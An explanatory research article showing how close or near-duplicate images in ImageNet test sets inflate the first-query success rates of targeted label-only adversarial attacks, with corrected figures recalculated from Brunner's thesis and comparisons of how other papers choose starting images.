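# Near-duplicate images in test sets and the evaluation of adversarial attacks

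## How attacks on image classifiers are scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "minibus" or "goldfinch". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) includes two photographs of a bagel that look the same to a human, but the classifier labels the second one a piano.

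Researchers look for such pictures with search procedures called adversarial attacks. They run the attacks on standard collections of labelled photographs, chiefly ImageNet (1,000 classes) and CIFAR-10 (ten classes, in thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels), and measure how often an attack works and how much effort it takes. Both measurements depend on the rule for deciding whether an attack has worked. The usual rule is flawed because some ordinary, unaltered photographs satisfy it. If a test set contains such a photograph, an attack can be counted as successful before its search begins.

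### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, the target class. The difference is large on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are similar. *Copy and Paste* (Brunner, Diehl and Knoll, 2019) leaves untargeted attacks out of its experiments because an attack could count as successful just by changing the label from one dog breed to another. In targeted experiments, researchers usually choose the target class at random for each attacked image. The attacked image and its target class form a test pair.

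Attackers also differ in what they can observe. With full access to a neural network's internals, an attacker can calculate which pixel changes push the output towards the target class. An attacker who sees only the classifier's confidence scores can still estimate these changes, because a small change in the picture produces a small change in the scores. In a label-only attack, also called a decision-based or hard-label attack, the attacker sees only the top label. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the real example of photo-tagging apps, which label a user's pictures without showing scores.

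A query consists of sending the classifier one image and receiving one answer, and queries are the label-only attacker's main expense. In tests by Ilyas and colleagues on an ImageNet classifier, a targeted attack needed a median of 11,550 queries when the classifier returned scores and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label. One commercial service they describe charged $2.40 per thousand queries, so 2.7 million would cost about $6,500 for a single image. Much of the later work on label-only attacks is aimed at reducing the number of queries.

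### Two distances and a threshold

To a computer a colour picture is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), here scaled to run from 0 to 1. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 of them. Two distances between pictures x and y are in common use:

- L2 = √( (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₖ − yₖ)² ), the ordinary straight-line distance, where k is the number of values;
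- L-infinity = the largest single difference |xᵢ − yᵢ|.

An L-infinity distance of 0.05 means that no pixel value differs by more than a twentieth of the full range, or about 13 steps out of 255. L2 distance combines all the differences, so a faint change across the whole image can have the same L2 distance as a strong change in one corner.

Researchers then fix a success threshold, the largest distance from the attacked image at which a result still counts. Ilyas and colleagues used 0.05 in L-infinity. Brunner, Diehl and Knoll measured in L2 and set the limit at 25.89, a value that Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept for a doctoral thesis. It is the L2 distance of a picture in which every value has moved by the full 0.05:

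√(268,203 × 0.05²) = √268,203 × 0.05 ≈ 517.88 × 0.05 ≈ 25.89

This conversion holds in only one direction. Two pictures within 0.05 of each other by L-infinity are also within 25.89 by L2, but many pairs within 25.89 by L2 far exceed the L-infinity limit. The square of 25.89 is about 670, so two pictures can differ by the whole range from 0 to 1 on 670 values and stay within the L2 limit, which is enough to turn a patch of nearly 15 by 15 pixels from white to black.

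The L2 distance also depends on image size. A root-mean-square change of 0.05 per color value gives an L2 distance of 19.40 for images of 224 by 224 pixels and 2.77 for CIFAR's images of 32 by 32 pixels.

### How a label-only attack proceeds

A label-only attacker who starts from the attacked image and changes it a little learns almost nothing, because the label stays the same. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, got round this by starting at the other end. Their Boundary Attack begins with a starting image, which is any picture that the classifier already labels as the target class. An ordinary photograph of that class will do. From there the attack repeats a short cycle:

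1. Take a random sideways step, which changes the picture but keeps its distance from the attacked image the same.
2. Query the classifier. If the label is no longer the target class, throw the step away and try another.
3. If the label has held, take a small step towards the attacked image and query again, keeping the step on the same condition.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. It shortens the sideways steps if far fewer than half of them keep the target label, and it stops once the steps towards the attacked image have shrunk to zero. The current picture always has the target label, and only its distance from the attacked image changes.

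Brunner shows one run of a refined version of this attack, which started from a whole photograph of a lion at a distance of 152.68 from the attacked image. The distance fell to 55.30 after 500 queries, 41.38 after 2,500, 29.27 after 5,000 and 22.37 after 10,000, so the run crossed the threshold of 25.89 between 5,000 and 10,000 queries. The first 97 or so units of distance took at most 500 queries and the last few took thousands, so an attack that starts from a much nearer image avoids many queries.

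Attackers still rely on such photographs. The attack in *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also receives at least one picture of the target class, but uses it to choose a search direction instead of walking back from it.

### Success rates and query counts

The success rate at a query budget is the share of test pairs for which the attack finds a picture that has the target label and lies within the threshold, using no more than that many queries. For example, Yuan and colleagues report success rates on ImageNet of 17.1% at 500 queries and 40.2% at 5,000.

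The other usual figure is the median number of queries until success. Suppose four of five attacks succeed, after 900, 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 queries, and the fifth never does. The mean over all five depends on the number the experimenter records for the failure. Recording 10,000 queries gives a mean of 4,580, and recording 100,000 gives 22,580. The median is 4,000 in both cases. Brunner prefers the median for this reason, and points out that it is safe to calculate whenever more than half of the attacks succeed.

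Yuan and colleagues instead take their means and medians over successful runs only, so they print them next to the success rate, and the two have to be read together. In their ImageNet results, with a budget of 5,000 queries, an older attack called Bounce has a median of 749.5 queries and another called HSJA has a median of 994, but Bounce succeeded on only 29.0% of the pairs and HSJA on 35.5%. Some of the difference in medians may come from pairs on which HSJA succeeded slowly and Bounce failed, because those failures are left out of Bounce's median. By Brunner's method, neither attack would have a median. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) warns more generally that an attack can use fewer queries just by accepting a lower success rate or a larger distance.

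Some papers report a typical distance instead. Brendel and colleagues, for example, scored their attack by the median squared L2 distance it reached. *Back in Black* (2021), which compares attacks of this kind, objects that a median distance alone doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

A success on the first query affects both main figures, raising the success rate at every budget and lowering the median number of queries.

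### Why an unaltered photograph can pass

Yuan and colleagues define a targeted adversarial example as an image that the classifier gives the target label and whose distance from the attacked image is no greater than the threshold. The definition does not depend on where the image came from or whether the label is wrong. An attack that starts from an image of the target class therefore meets the first condition before its search begins. As Brunner notes, its success then depends only on distance.

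Now suppose that the target class is "lion", the attacked image shows something else, and the test set contains a real photograph of a lion at a distance of 20 from the attacked image. The classifier labels the photograph a lion, so both conditions hold. The experimenter records that the classifier was fooled after one query, even though its label is correct.

Brendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they use "adversarial" loosely, without meaning that the classifier's decision is wrong. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) starts from the broadest definition, on which an adversarial example is an input built so that the classifier's label differs from the true label. Even this is stricter than Brendel and colleagues' usage, because it requires the classifier to be wrong. To apply it, somebody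 has to supply the true label of every picture an attack produces. Researchers therefore adopted a substitute, which assumes that any picture within the threshold still shows what the original showed. The lion at a distance of 20 is a counterexample to that assumption.

The assumption fails even outside contrived cases. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the picture by an L2 distance of 19. Replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed another picture by 22. Both edits would fall within the limit of 25.89 for pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, but only the pineapple edit would fall within the 19.40 that the same rule gives at 224 by 224. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested the assumption on people. When the researchers changed about 4% of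 the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, participants gave the correct digit only 3% of the time.

Those researchers constructed their images to make the point. Goodfellow's lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) are more like the lion example, because they compare digits of different classes from the MNIST handwriting dataset. The L2 distance between one pair, a 7 and a 9, is 3.21, which may be smaller than the distance between either digit and a noisy copy of itself. The L-infinity distance between the same two digits is 0.996, almost the maximum possible.

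A different measure of similarity does not obviously close the gap. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) adds limits on structural similarity (SSIM), a score meant to follow human judgement, where 1 is a perfect match. It counts a targeted attack as successful only if the SSIM is at least 0.75. But when Brunner blended a clearly visible husky into a photograph of a lighthouse, the result still scored 0.98.

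### Close images and near-duplicates

A close image is an unaltered image of the target class that lies within the success threshold of the attacked image. The first-query success rate is the share of test pairs that have a close image, which counts as a success without any search. A near-duplicate is a crop, resize, edit or second shot of the same photograph or scene, whatever its pixel distance. An exact duplicate is the same file or the same pixel content appearing twice.

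An image can be both a close image and a near-duplicate. Saving the attacked photograph again with slightly stronger compression changes most of its pixel values by a hundredth or two, far less than the threshold. If the dataset also lists that copy under the target class, the copy is a close image.

Two pictures with nothing in common but their background can be close as well. Take two product photographs on pure white, one of a small grey nail and one of a small grey safety pin, and let them differ by 0.5 on 1% of their values. The distance is

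√(0.01 × 268,203 × 0.5²) ≈ 25.89

which is exactly the threshold. The differing area would fill a square of about 30 by 30 pixels, ample room for a recognisable object, and if the objects were any smaller or paler the pair would be inside the limit. Neither photograph is a copy of the other. The L-infinity rule behind the threshold would have rejected the pair at once, since 0.5 is ten times 0.05. Pairs like this one get in through the conversion to L2.

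When a photographer moves slightly between two shots of the same scene, every edge lands on different pixels, so the distance between the pictures is large even though a person would call them the same. Sharif and colleagues report that 32-by-32-pixel thumbnails that earlier researchers had slightly shifted or rotated were at least 15.83 from their originals in L2, while the 0.05 rule would allow 2.77. The greatest possible distance is 55.43, so 15.83 is 29% of it, about the same share as between Brunner's lion and the photograph it was meant to imitate.

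## An experiment in which some attacks succeeded at the first query

Brunner's thesis compares label-only attacks on ImageNet and incidentally shows how often close images turn up in an ordinary experiment. They appeared in about 2% of test pairs, and several attacks had a success rate above zero before their search began. Because the thesis reports dozens of attacks on the same test pairs, readers can work out how much this distorted each result. The close images made little difference to the strongest attacks but accounted for half or more of the successes of the weakest.

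### The test pairs and the starting images

Brunner picked 200 photographs at random from ImageNet's validation set, which holds 50,000 labelled pictures that the classifier never saw in training. Each photograph received a random target class, and every attack used the same 200 pairs. The classifier was Inception-v3, a neural network that labels 78% of ordinary pictures correctly. It ran as a separate program that took one image at a time and returned only the top label. An attack could send up to 15,000 queries per pair, which took about five minutes. The success threshold was 25.89 in L2 distance. Testing 44 configurations took more than 30 days on a desktop computer.

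Most of these attacks began from the closest available picture of the target class. For each pair, Brunner took all the validation pictures that the classifier labelled as the target class, calculated their distances from the attacked image, and chose the smallest:

starting image = the x that minimises ‖x − attacked image‖₂, where x ranges over the pictures that the classifier labels as the target class.

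The validation set averages 50 pictures per class, so the search covers about 50 candidates for each pair and about 10,000 for the whole experiment. An attacker can calculate the distances without sending any queries.

Whenever the validation set contains a close image for a pair, an attack that begins this way starts from that image. An attack that started from a random image of the target class would pick a given close image only about once in 50 tries, and the experimenter would probably never notice the problem.

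Even the closest picture of the target class is usually far from the attacked image. Brunner notes that full pictures of that class are routinely at a distance of more than 100, about four times the threshold. For one photograph of a tow truck, the closest picture of a cairn terrier was at a distance of 206.69.

### Four successes without a search

The experiment began with three refinements of Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, which takes its sideways steps in random directions. The refinements make those directions less random. The first draws the steps from Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern. The second concentrates each step on the parts of the picture that still differ from the attacked image. The third calculates a promising direction on a surrogate, a second neural network whose internals the attacker can see, and bends each step slightly towards it.

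Brunner tested all eight combinations. Within 15,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 35% of the pairs without refinements and on 94% with all three. Brunner's curves of success rate against number of queries began slightly above zero. According to the caption, this was because the search for a starting image had, for a few pairs, found a picture of the target class that was already very close to the attacked image, so the attack counted as successful after its first query.

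The clearest evidence of how many pairs this affected comes from the label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues, known as NES (natural evolutionary strategies), which Brunner also tested. According to Brunner, no NES run succeeded before 276,000 queries, more than 18 times the budget. The attack's success rate should therefore be zero at every budget in the experiment, but the thesis lists it as 0.02 at every budget from 500 to 15,000 queries.

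The attack succeeded at the first query on four of the 200 pairs (2%). Brunner explains in a footnote that in these cases the validation set happened to contain a picture of the target class very close to the attacked image, so they automatically counted as successes.

Other results fit this figure. Every run on these pairs that started from the closest image has a success rate of at least 0.02 at 500 queries, and seven versions of the Boundary Attack, including the plain one, have exactly 0.02. Going by the printed figures, those seven gained nothing from their first 500 queries, so their success rate at that point reflects only the test set. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because they all attacked the same 200 pairs from the same starting images, including the four close ones.

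### Success rates without the four pairs

The natural correction is to leave out the pairs that have a close image and recalculate the success rate on the others. Let s be the reported success rate, f the first-query success rate and N the number of pairs. Every pair with a close image is among the successes, so sN − fN successes remain after the removal, out of N − fN pairs. Dividing one by the other gives

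corrected success rate = (s − f) / (1 − f).

The attack with all three refinements has s = 0.94, or 188 successes in 200. Excluding the four close pairs leaves 184 successes in 196, or 0.939.

The table applies the same correction to several of Brunner's results. It includes two attacks not yet described. The first, by Cheng and colleagues, turns the label-only problem into one of estimating directions, and it did badly in this experiment. The second is a deliberately extreme version of the Boundary Attack that uses only the broadest, smoothest noise patterns. Brunner included it in a search for the best pattern size, and it stopped making progress almost immediately.

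| Attack | Queries allowed | Reported success rate | Successes in 200 pairs | Rate without the four close pairs | Share of successes due to close images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, all three refinements | 15,000 | 0.94 | 188 | 0.939 | 2% |
| Boundary Attack, plain | 15,000 | 0.35 | 70 | 0.337 | 6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | 15,000 | 0.09 | 18 | 0.071 | 22% |
| Boundary Attack, smoothest noise only | 15,000 | 0.04 | 8 | 0.020 | 50% |
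| Label-only NES | 15,000 | 0.02 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Boundary Attack, all three refinements | 500 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.031 | 40% |
| Boundary Attack, plain | 500 | 0.02 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

The correction changes the success rates themselves very little. It lowers the reported rate by f(1 − s)/(1 − f), which reaches its maximum, f, when the attack has no successes beyond those at the first query. With f = 0.02, no success rate can fall by more than two percentage points, and a rate of 0.94 falls by about 0.1 points.

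The last column varies far more. It is f divided by s, so it grows as the attack gets weaker or the budget gets smaller. Even for the strongest attack in the table, 40% of successes at 500 queries are due to the test set. At small budgets, where attacks are compared on query efficiency, a few such successes make up much of the total.

An attack that succeeds on 184 of the other 196 pairs would probably also have succeeded on most of the four close pairs if it had started from more distant images. NES, which succeeded on none of the other pairs within the budget, would probably have failed on most of the four.

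### What happens to comparisons between attacks

If two attacks both start from the closest image on the same pairs, the correction cannot change which has the higher success rate, because it subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides both by the same number. A gap of 10 percentage points becomes 10.2.

Ratios between success rates are less stable. At 15,000 queries, the version with the smoothest noise succeeded on 4% of the pairs and a version with somewhat finer noise on 10%, 2.5 times as many. Without the close pairs, they had 4 and 16 successes, a ratio of 4. At 1,000 queries, the attack with all three refinements had a success rate of 0.13 and the plain attack 0.03. That ratio is about 4 as reported and 11 after the correction, but the plain attack has only two successes left, so one more or fewer would change the ratio greatly.

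In both examples, the successes at the first query make the weaker attack look better than it is. If anything, then, the close images led Brunner to understate the benefit of the refinements.

The comparison is less fair when one of the attacks does not start from an image of the target class. Brunner also tested transfer attacks, which alter the attacked image until it fools a surrogate network and then try the result on the real classifier. These attacks start from the attacked image or a slightly noisy copy of it, so they cannot succeed merely because the validation set contains another image close to it.

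At 15,000 queries, a transfer attack called PGD (projected gradient descent) had a success rate of 0.37, against 0.35 for the plain Boundary Attack. Without the four pairs, the Boundary Attack drops to 0.337. PGD's new rate depends on how many of those pairs it solved. If it solved all four, its rate becomes 70 in 196, or 0.357. If it solved none, its rate becomes 74 in 196, or 0.378. The gap without the four pairs is therefore between two and four points, compared with the reported two. This is still a small difference, but it could matter when comparing attacks with closer success rates.

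### Medians without the four pairs

Removing the four close pairs also shifts the median number of queries up by two places in the ordered list, because those pairs have the lowest query counts. With all 200 pairs, the median lies between the 100th and the 101st. With the remaining 196, it lies between the 98th and the 99th, which were originally the 102nd and the 103rd.

The effect of moving the median two places depends on how quickly successes were accumulating at that point. The attack with all three refinements had a reported median of 3,906 queries. Its success rate rose from 0.34 at 2,500 queries to 0.65 at 5,000, which is 62 more pairs, or about one every 40 queries. Moving two places therefore adds roughly 80 queries, which raises the median by 2%, to a little under 4,000.

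The median would shift by more queries for slower attacks. The attack that used only the refinement concentrating on differing parts of the picture had a median of 13,914 queries. Between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, it succeeded on about one more pair every 167 queries, so its median would shift by around 330 queries.

The plain attack never reached a success rate of 50%, so it has no median within the budget. Brunner extended the last stretch of the success curve in a straight line and estimated a median of 25,357 queries. The corrected success rate reaches 0.50 when the reported rate reaches (1 + f)/2, or 0.51. The plain attack gained 0.07 in its last 5,000 queries, so at that rate the extra 0.01 takes about 700 more queries, which raises the estimate to roughly 26,100.

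Brunner's main finding still holds, because the refinements cut both the reported and the corrected median by about 85%.

One median in the thesis would disappear without the close pairs. An attack that used only a surrogate, the network ResNet-101, had a success rate of 0.51 and a median of 14,207 queries. On the rounded figures, this is 102 successes in 200. Removing the four close pairs, all of which counted as successes, leaves 98 in 196. That is exactly half, which is just too few for a median under Brunner's rule.

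### The same pairs in a comparison of classifiers

Later in the thesis, Brunner ran a fixed attack on nine neural networks to see which was hardest to fool, rather than testing many attacks on one classifier. Brunner used the same 200 pairs as before and does not mention removing the close ones. The attacks all used images of 299 by 299 pixels, even though some of the networks work at other sizes, so the distances between pictures stayed the same and the close pairs remained.

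One version of the attack in this comparison started from the closest image and used no surrogate. At 500 queries, its success rate was between 0.03 and 0.05 on every network. If the four close pairs counted as successes on every network, they made up 40% to 67% of the total for each. That leaves only two to six other successful pairs per network, so these results are almost useless for judging which network is more robust.

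At 15,000 queries, however, the lowest success rate was 0.72, against EfficientNet-B7, a network that had trained on an additional 300 million unlabelled pictures. The highest was 0.92, against one of the Vision Transformers, a newer design. The corrected rates, 0.714 and 0.918, do not change the comparison.

The number of attacks that succeed at the first query may not be four for every network. A close image produces such a success only if the network gives it the target label. If the network mislabels it, the attacker has to start from the next closest image that the network labels as the target class, which may lie outside the threshold. A less accurate classifier could therefore look slightly more robust because it mislabels the close images.

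Brunner did exclude some targets from another experiment. To test older, pre-neural methods of image recognition, Brunner built a smaller task with ten classes and dropped "chain saw" and "church" as target classes because several of the older classifiers hardly ever recognised them. An attacker can't easily get a classifier to return a label it almost never gives, so those targets would have made poor classifiers look robust. Brunner did not exclude close images, which have the opposite effect of making classifiers look less robust than they are.

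The 2% figure does not apply to the stronger attack that Brunner used for the remaining comparisons, because that attack started from the attacked photograph with a small patch of the target class pasted in. *Copy and Paste* had already reported that some of these starting images are also within the threshold, but they are not close images, because the experimenter made them.

### How far the 2% figure can be trusted

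Brunner rounds success rates to two decimals. One pair in 200 is 0.005, so a printed 0.02 is exactly four pairs, but it could also be three or five, depending on how halves were rounded. This hardly affects the strong attacks. The corrected rate for the best attack is 0.94 to two decimals in all three cases. For the attack by Cheng and colleagues, it is 0.076 with three close pairs, 0.071 with four and 0.067 with five.

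The figure is more uncertain when used to predict other experiments. Four close pairs in 200 is a small count, so the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from about 0.8% to 5% (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts). Another 200 random pairs from the same validation set could easily contain two close pairs, or eight. This doesn't affect the corrections above, which concern only the 200 pairs that Brunner used.

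An earlier experiment by the same group gives a different result. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which Brunner wrote with Diehl, Truong Le and Knoll, introduced the refined Boundary Attack and tested it on 1,000 random pairs. The classifier, the threshold and the budget were the same as in the thesis, and the attacks again started from the closest validation picture of the target class. The success rates of the weaker attacks nevertheless differ at the low end:

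| Attack | 1,000 pairs, 500 queries | 1,000 pairs, 15,000 queries | 200 pairs, 500 queries | 200 pairs, 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only NES | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Boundary Attack, plain | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At a first-query success rate of 2%, the larger set would contain 20 close pairs. The first-query rate cannot be higher than the plain Boundary Attack's success rate at 500 queries, because that rate includes any success at the first query. The rate at 500 queries is printed as 0.01, which means at most 15 close pairs in 1,000. If the experimenters counted close images in the same way for NES, that result lowers the maximum to five.

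The two sets of pairs also overlap. The examples illustrated in *Guessing Smart* include a goose with the target class "lipstick", a cello with "black stork" and a snowplow with "Chesapeake Bay retriever". All three combinations are also in the thesis's list of 200, which is very unlikely to happen by chance when the targets are random. If the larger set contained all 200 pairs, the four close ones would make up 0.4% of it, which would still be rounded to 0.00. But the other 800 pairs could then include at most one more close pair, whereas a steady rate of 2% would give 16. Brunner's footnote explains the 0.02 for NES in the thesis, but not the 0.00 in the earlier paper.

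A flat success rate is not enough to show that close images caused the successes. In *Guessing Smart*, the success rate of the attack by Cheng and colleagues stays at 0.04 from 500 to 5,000 queries, much as that of NES stays at 0.02 in the thesis. If the plain Boundary Attack, with the same starting images, had succeeded on only 1% of the pairs by 500 queries, close images cannot account for all of that 0.04, and at least some of the successes must have come from something the attack did early on. The evidence for close images is stronger in the thesis because Brunner checked the individual runs and reports what happened in them.

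*Copy and Paste* also gives results for 1,000 pairs where the attack starts from the closest image. These results match one row of *Guessing Smart* to the last digit, including the median of 5,485 queries, so they add no new measurement.

The thesis's ten-class experiment, which used a different set of 200 pairs, gives another upper bound. Attacks on one version of Inception-v3 that started from the closest image had a success rate of 0.01 at 500 queries, so at most three of those pairs can have had a close image that this network recognised. Both upper bounds are below 2%, though within the confidence interval. For random ImageNet pairs at this threshold, 2% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

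### Copies of one photograph, or merely plain pictures

Brunner says that the close images were very near the attacked ones but doesn't say what they showed. They could have been near-duplicates that ImageNet lists under different classes, or unrelated pictures with so little in them that their pixel values were nearly the same. The thesis doesn't establish which, so what follows is an inference from the numbers.

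Random target classes make near-duplicates an unlikely explanation. Suppose, very generously, that every one of the 200 attacked photographs had a copy in the validation set under one other class, and that all of these copies were within the threshold. ImageNet has 999 other classes, so a random target would be the right one with a probability of 1 in 999. Over 200 pairs the expected number of hits is

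200 × 1/999 ≈ 0.2.

Four attacks in the experiment succeeded at the first query. If near-duplicates were expected to produce 0.2 such successes, the chance of four or more would be below 1 in 10,000. To expect four, each photograph would need copies in about 20 different classes on average. The chance of at least one is around 18% on the same generous assumption, so a near-duplicate could still explain one of the four.

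Plain pictures avoid this difficulty because one can be close to many other pictures. If a tenth of the attacked photographs, or 20, were plain enough to have a close image in a fifth of all classes, the expected number of hits would be 20 × 0.2 = 4. The fractions are invented to illustrate how a few unusual photographs could produce the result without any copying. A single picture that appeared in ImageNet under dozens of labels would have the same effect, so the argument counts against ordinary pairs of copies but not against every kind of duplicate.

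The pictures would have to be very plain. The threshold of 25.89 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 0.05 per colour value. When two pictures have the same average colour and unrelated patterns, the mean squared difference between them is the sum of their variances, where the variance measures how far the values in a picture spread around their average. For two equally plain pictures to fall within the threshold, the standard deviation of each can be at most

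0.05 / √2 ≈ 0.035,

or about nine steps out of 255. A foggy sky might qualify, but a typical street scene would not. By comparison, a distance of 100, which Brunner describes as routine for full pictures of the target class, means a root-mean-square difference of 0.19. Pictures that share a layout, like the nail and the safety pin on white, can have more contrast than this calculation allows, because the parts that match cancel out.

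An appendix to the thesis lists all 200 pairs, with the number of each attacked photograph, its correct class and its target class. It does not give distances or mark the four close pairs. Most of the class combinations are unrelated, as expected from random choice, such as a ladybug with "revolver" or a bagel with "dingo". It is hard to see how one photograph could have been given both labels in either pair.

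A near-duplicate is more plausible for a few combinations. Two people might label the same scene differently in the case of a papillon with "Chihuahua", a garbage truck with "fire engine" or a pop bottle with "whiskey jug". A loupe with "hook", a shovel with "loupe" and a hair slide with "football helmet" are also more plausible, because sellers often photograph such small objects alone on a plain background. We cannot tell from the class names which of these combinations, if any, were among the four. Anyone with the validation set could find out by calculating the roughly 10,000 distances between the attacked photographs and the pictures of their target classes, and looking at the pairs below 25.89.

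## How the choice of starting image changes the query count

Brunner's attacks started from all four close images because they always used the nearest available image of the target class. Other researchers choose the starting image differently, and most of their rules would probably not have selected those four. The choice also affects the query count on every other test pair.

An attacker who accepts any wrong label can make a starting image by adding random noise to the attacked image. Duwe, Münz and Hoos do this in *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, increasing the noise until the label changes. This does not work for a targeted attack because, as Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019) point out in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, random noise will almost never produce one specific label.

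### Any picture, a random one or the nearest

Brendel and colleagues give no rule for choosing among the target-class pictures that can start their Boundary Attack.

Liu and colleagues' attack, qFool, can also start from an arbitrary picture. In their tests on 250 ImageNet photographs, they picked a random target class and a random picture from that class, and used the same picture for every attack they compared. qFool first searches the straight line between the starting picture and the attacked image for the point nearest the attacked image that still has the target label, and continues from there.

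*Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents DevoPatch, an attack that also uses randomly drawn starting images. DevoPatch covers part of the attacked photograph with a rectangle from a target-class picture and searches for the smallest rectangle that keeps the target label. The target-class pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, and the classifier must label them correctly.

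Suppose the validation set holds 50 pictures of the target class and exactly one of them is a close image. The closest-image rule always selects it, while a random draw has a 1/50 chance, or 2%. An attacker who draws ten different pictures and keeps the nearest has a 10/50 chance of finding it, or 20%.

Brunner's experiment had four pairs with a close image. If each had only one, the expected number of successes at the first query would be

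closest image: 4 × 1 = 4

random image: 4 × 1/50 = 0.08.

The chance that random draws would hit at least one of the four is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. The other 92% of such experiments would have no first-query successes. Two papers could therefore report first-query success rates of 2% and zero for the same attack on the same 200 pairs. A reader who overlooked how the starting images were chosen might attribute the difference to the attack.

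A random draw is more likely to pick a close image if the attacked photograph is so plain that several pictures of the target class are close to it. With five close images among the 50, a random draw picks one of them 10% of the time. The closest-image rule still picks one every time, so its advantage shrinks from a factor of 50 to a factor of 10.

The size of the collection also matters if the attacker searches it for the nearest picture. ImageNet's training set has about 1,200 pictures per class, 24 times as many as the validation set, so the attacker would have many more chances to find a close image. If the attacker draws a picture at random, only the proportion of close images matters, so a larger collection would not by itself make a close image more likely.

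The closest-image rule is still a fair way to attack, since a real attacker with a collection of images could use it too. The rule distorts the score only when the closest image is already within the threshold.

### How long the starting distance matters

A nearer start does not guarantee a better result in the long run. Liu and colleagues attacked one photograph of a school bus from nine starting images, three each of a French loaf, a golden retriever and a sunflower. They measured distance as the mean squared difference per colour value. Brunner's threshold for a close image would be 0.0025 (0.05²) on this measure, and the starting images were between 0.122 and 0.211 from the school bus. Converted to L2, even the nearest was about seven times as far away as the threshold allows.

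After about 100,000 queries, the nearest starting image led to a final distance of 0.000309 and the farthest to 0.000308. Across all nine runs, the correlation between starting and final distance was about −0.18, which is too weak to be evidence of a relationship with so few runs. The researchers suggest that two pictures with similar pixels may differ in the features the classifier uses.

Brendel and colleagues found something similar for untargeted attacks. They attacked one image ten times and got essentially two different solutions, both at about the same distance from the original. But they let the attack run until it stopped improving, which on one network took about 1.2 million queries per image. An attacker limited to 500 or 5,000 queries stops long before that, when a good starting image can still determine whether the attack succeeds.

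Chen and colleagues tested whether the random choice of starting images mattered. They kept the same 1,000 attacked photographs and drew new target-class pictures five times. The average area covered by the rectangle ranged from 22.2% to 23.8% of the photograph, and the average number of queries from 1,221 to 1,262. They also collected 100 pictures from the Internet, which worked about as well. Against one network, the rectangle covered 25.6% of the photograph with the Internet pictures and 24.1% with ImageNet pictures. An attacker evidently does not need to take starting images from the test set.

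These averages suggest that ordinary variation in the starting image is not a concern, but they would not reveal a few close images among 1,000 pairs. DevoPatch is also much less affected by close images, because it is scored by the area it covers. An image that differs slightly from the attacked one at every pixel is close in L2, but pasting all of it still counts as covering the whole photograph.

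The success rate is uninformative here for a different reason. It was 100% in all these runs, but the method can always fall back on almost the entire target-class picture, which the classifier already labels correctly. Only the area and the number of queries show how well the attack worked.

### Targeted label-only attacks since 2025

In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a training-set image as the starting image for their attack, ARS-OPT. The attack searches for the direction in which the target label appears at the shortest distance from the attacked image. It first tries the direction towards the training image.

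Close images still affect the attack when it uses the picture only as a direction. The attack looks for the first point along the line to the picture that has the target label. That point cannot be farther away than the picture, so if the picture lies within the threshold, the point does too. The same holds for qFool, and probably for GuidedRay (2026), which also takes a direction from a target-class picture.

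Xu and colleagues use the same starting image for a given target class in every attack they compare, which makes the comparison fair. The target class is the next one in the dataset's list. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so with 1,000 attacked images, about 100 share each starting image. Several of those 100 could be close to the starting image if it is unusually plain, but there might be none if it is ordinary. The number of close pairs could therefore depend heavily on which ten starting images are used.

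Their threshold is √(0.001 × k), where k is the number of colour values. For pictures of 299 by 299 pixels this is 16.4, stricter than Brunner's 25.89, so fewer unaltered pictures would fall within it. For targeted attacks on ImageNet, however, their main results are mean distances, which are less sensitive to close images than an early success rate is. If one pair in 1,000 had a distance of 10 instead of 60, the mean would fall by only 0.05. The table of results begins at 2,000 queries and omits the starting distances, so a reader cannot tell from it how many pairs began within the threshold.

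In *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) sampled 1,000 pairs of validation images from different classes, using one image in each pair as the attacked image and the other as the starting image. Their attack, TEA, keeps the outlines in the starting image and blends its smoother areas towards the attacked image. TEA needed 251 queries on average to cut the distance to the attacked image by 60%, compared with 845 for the next fastest attack.

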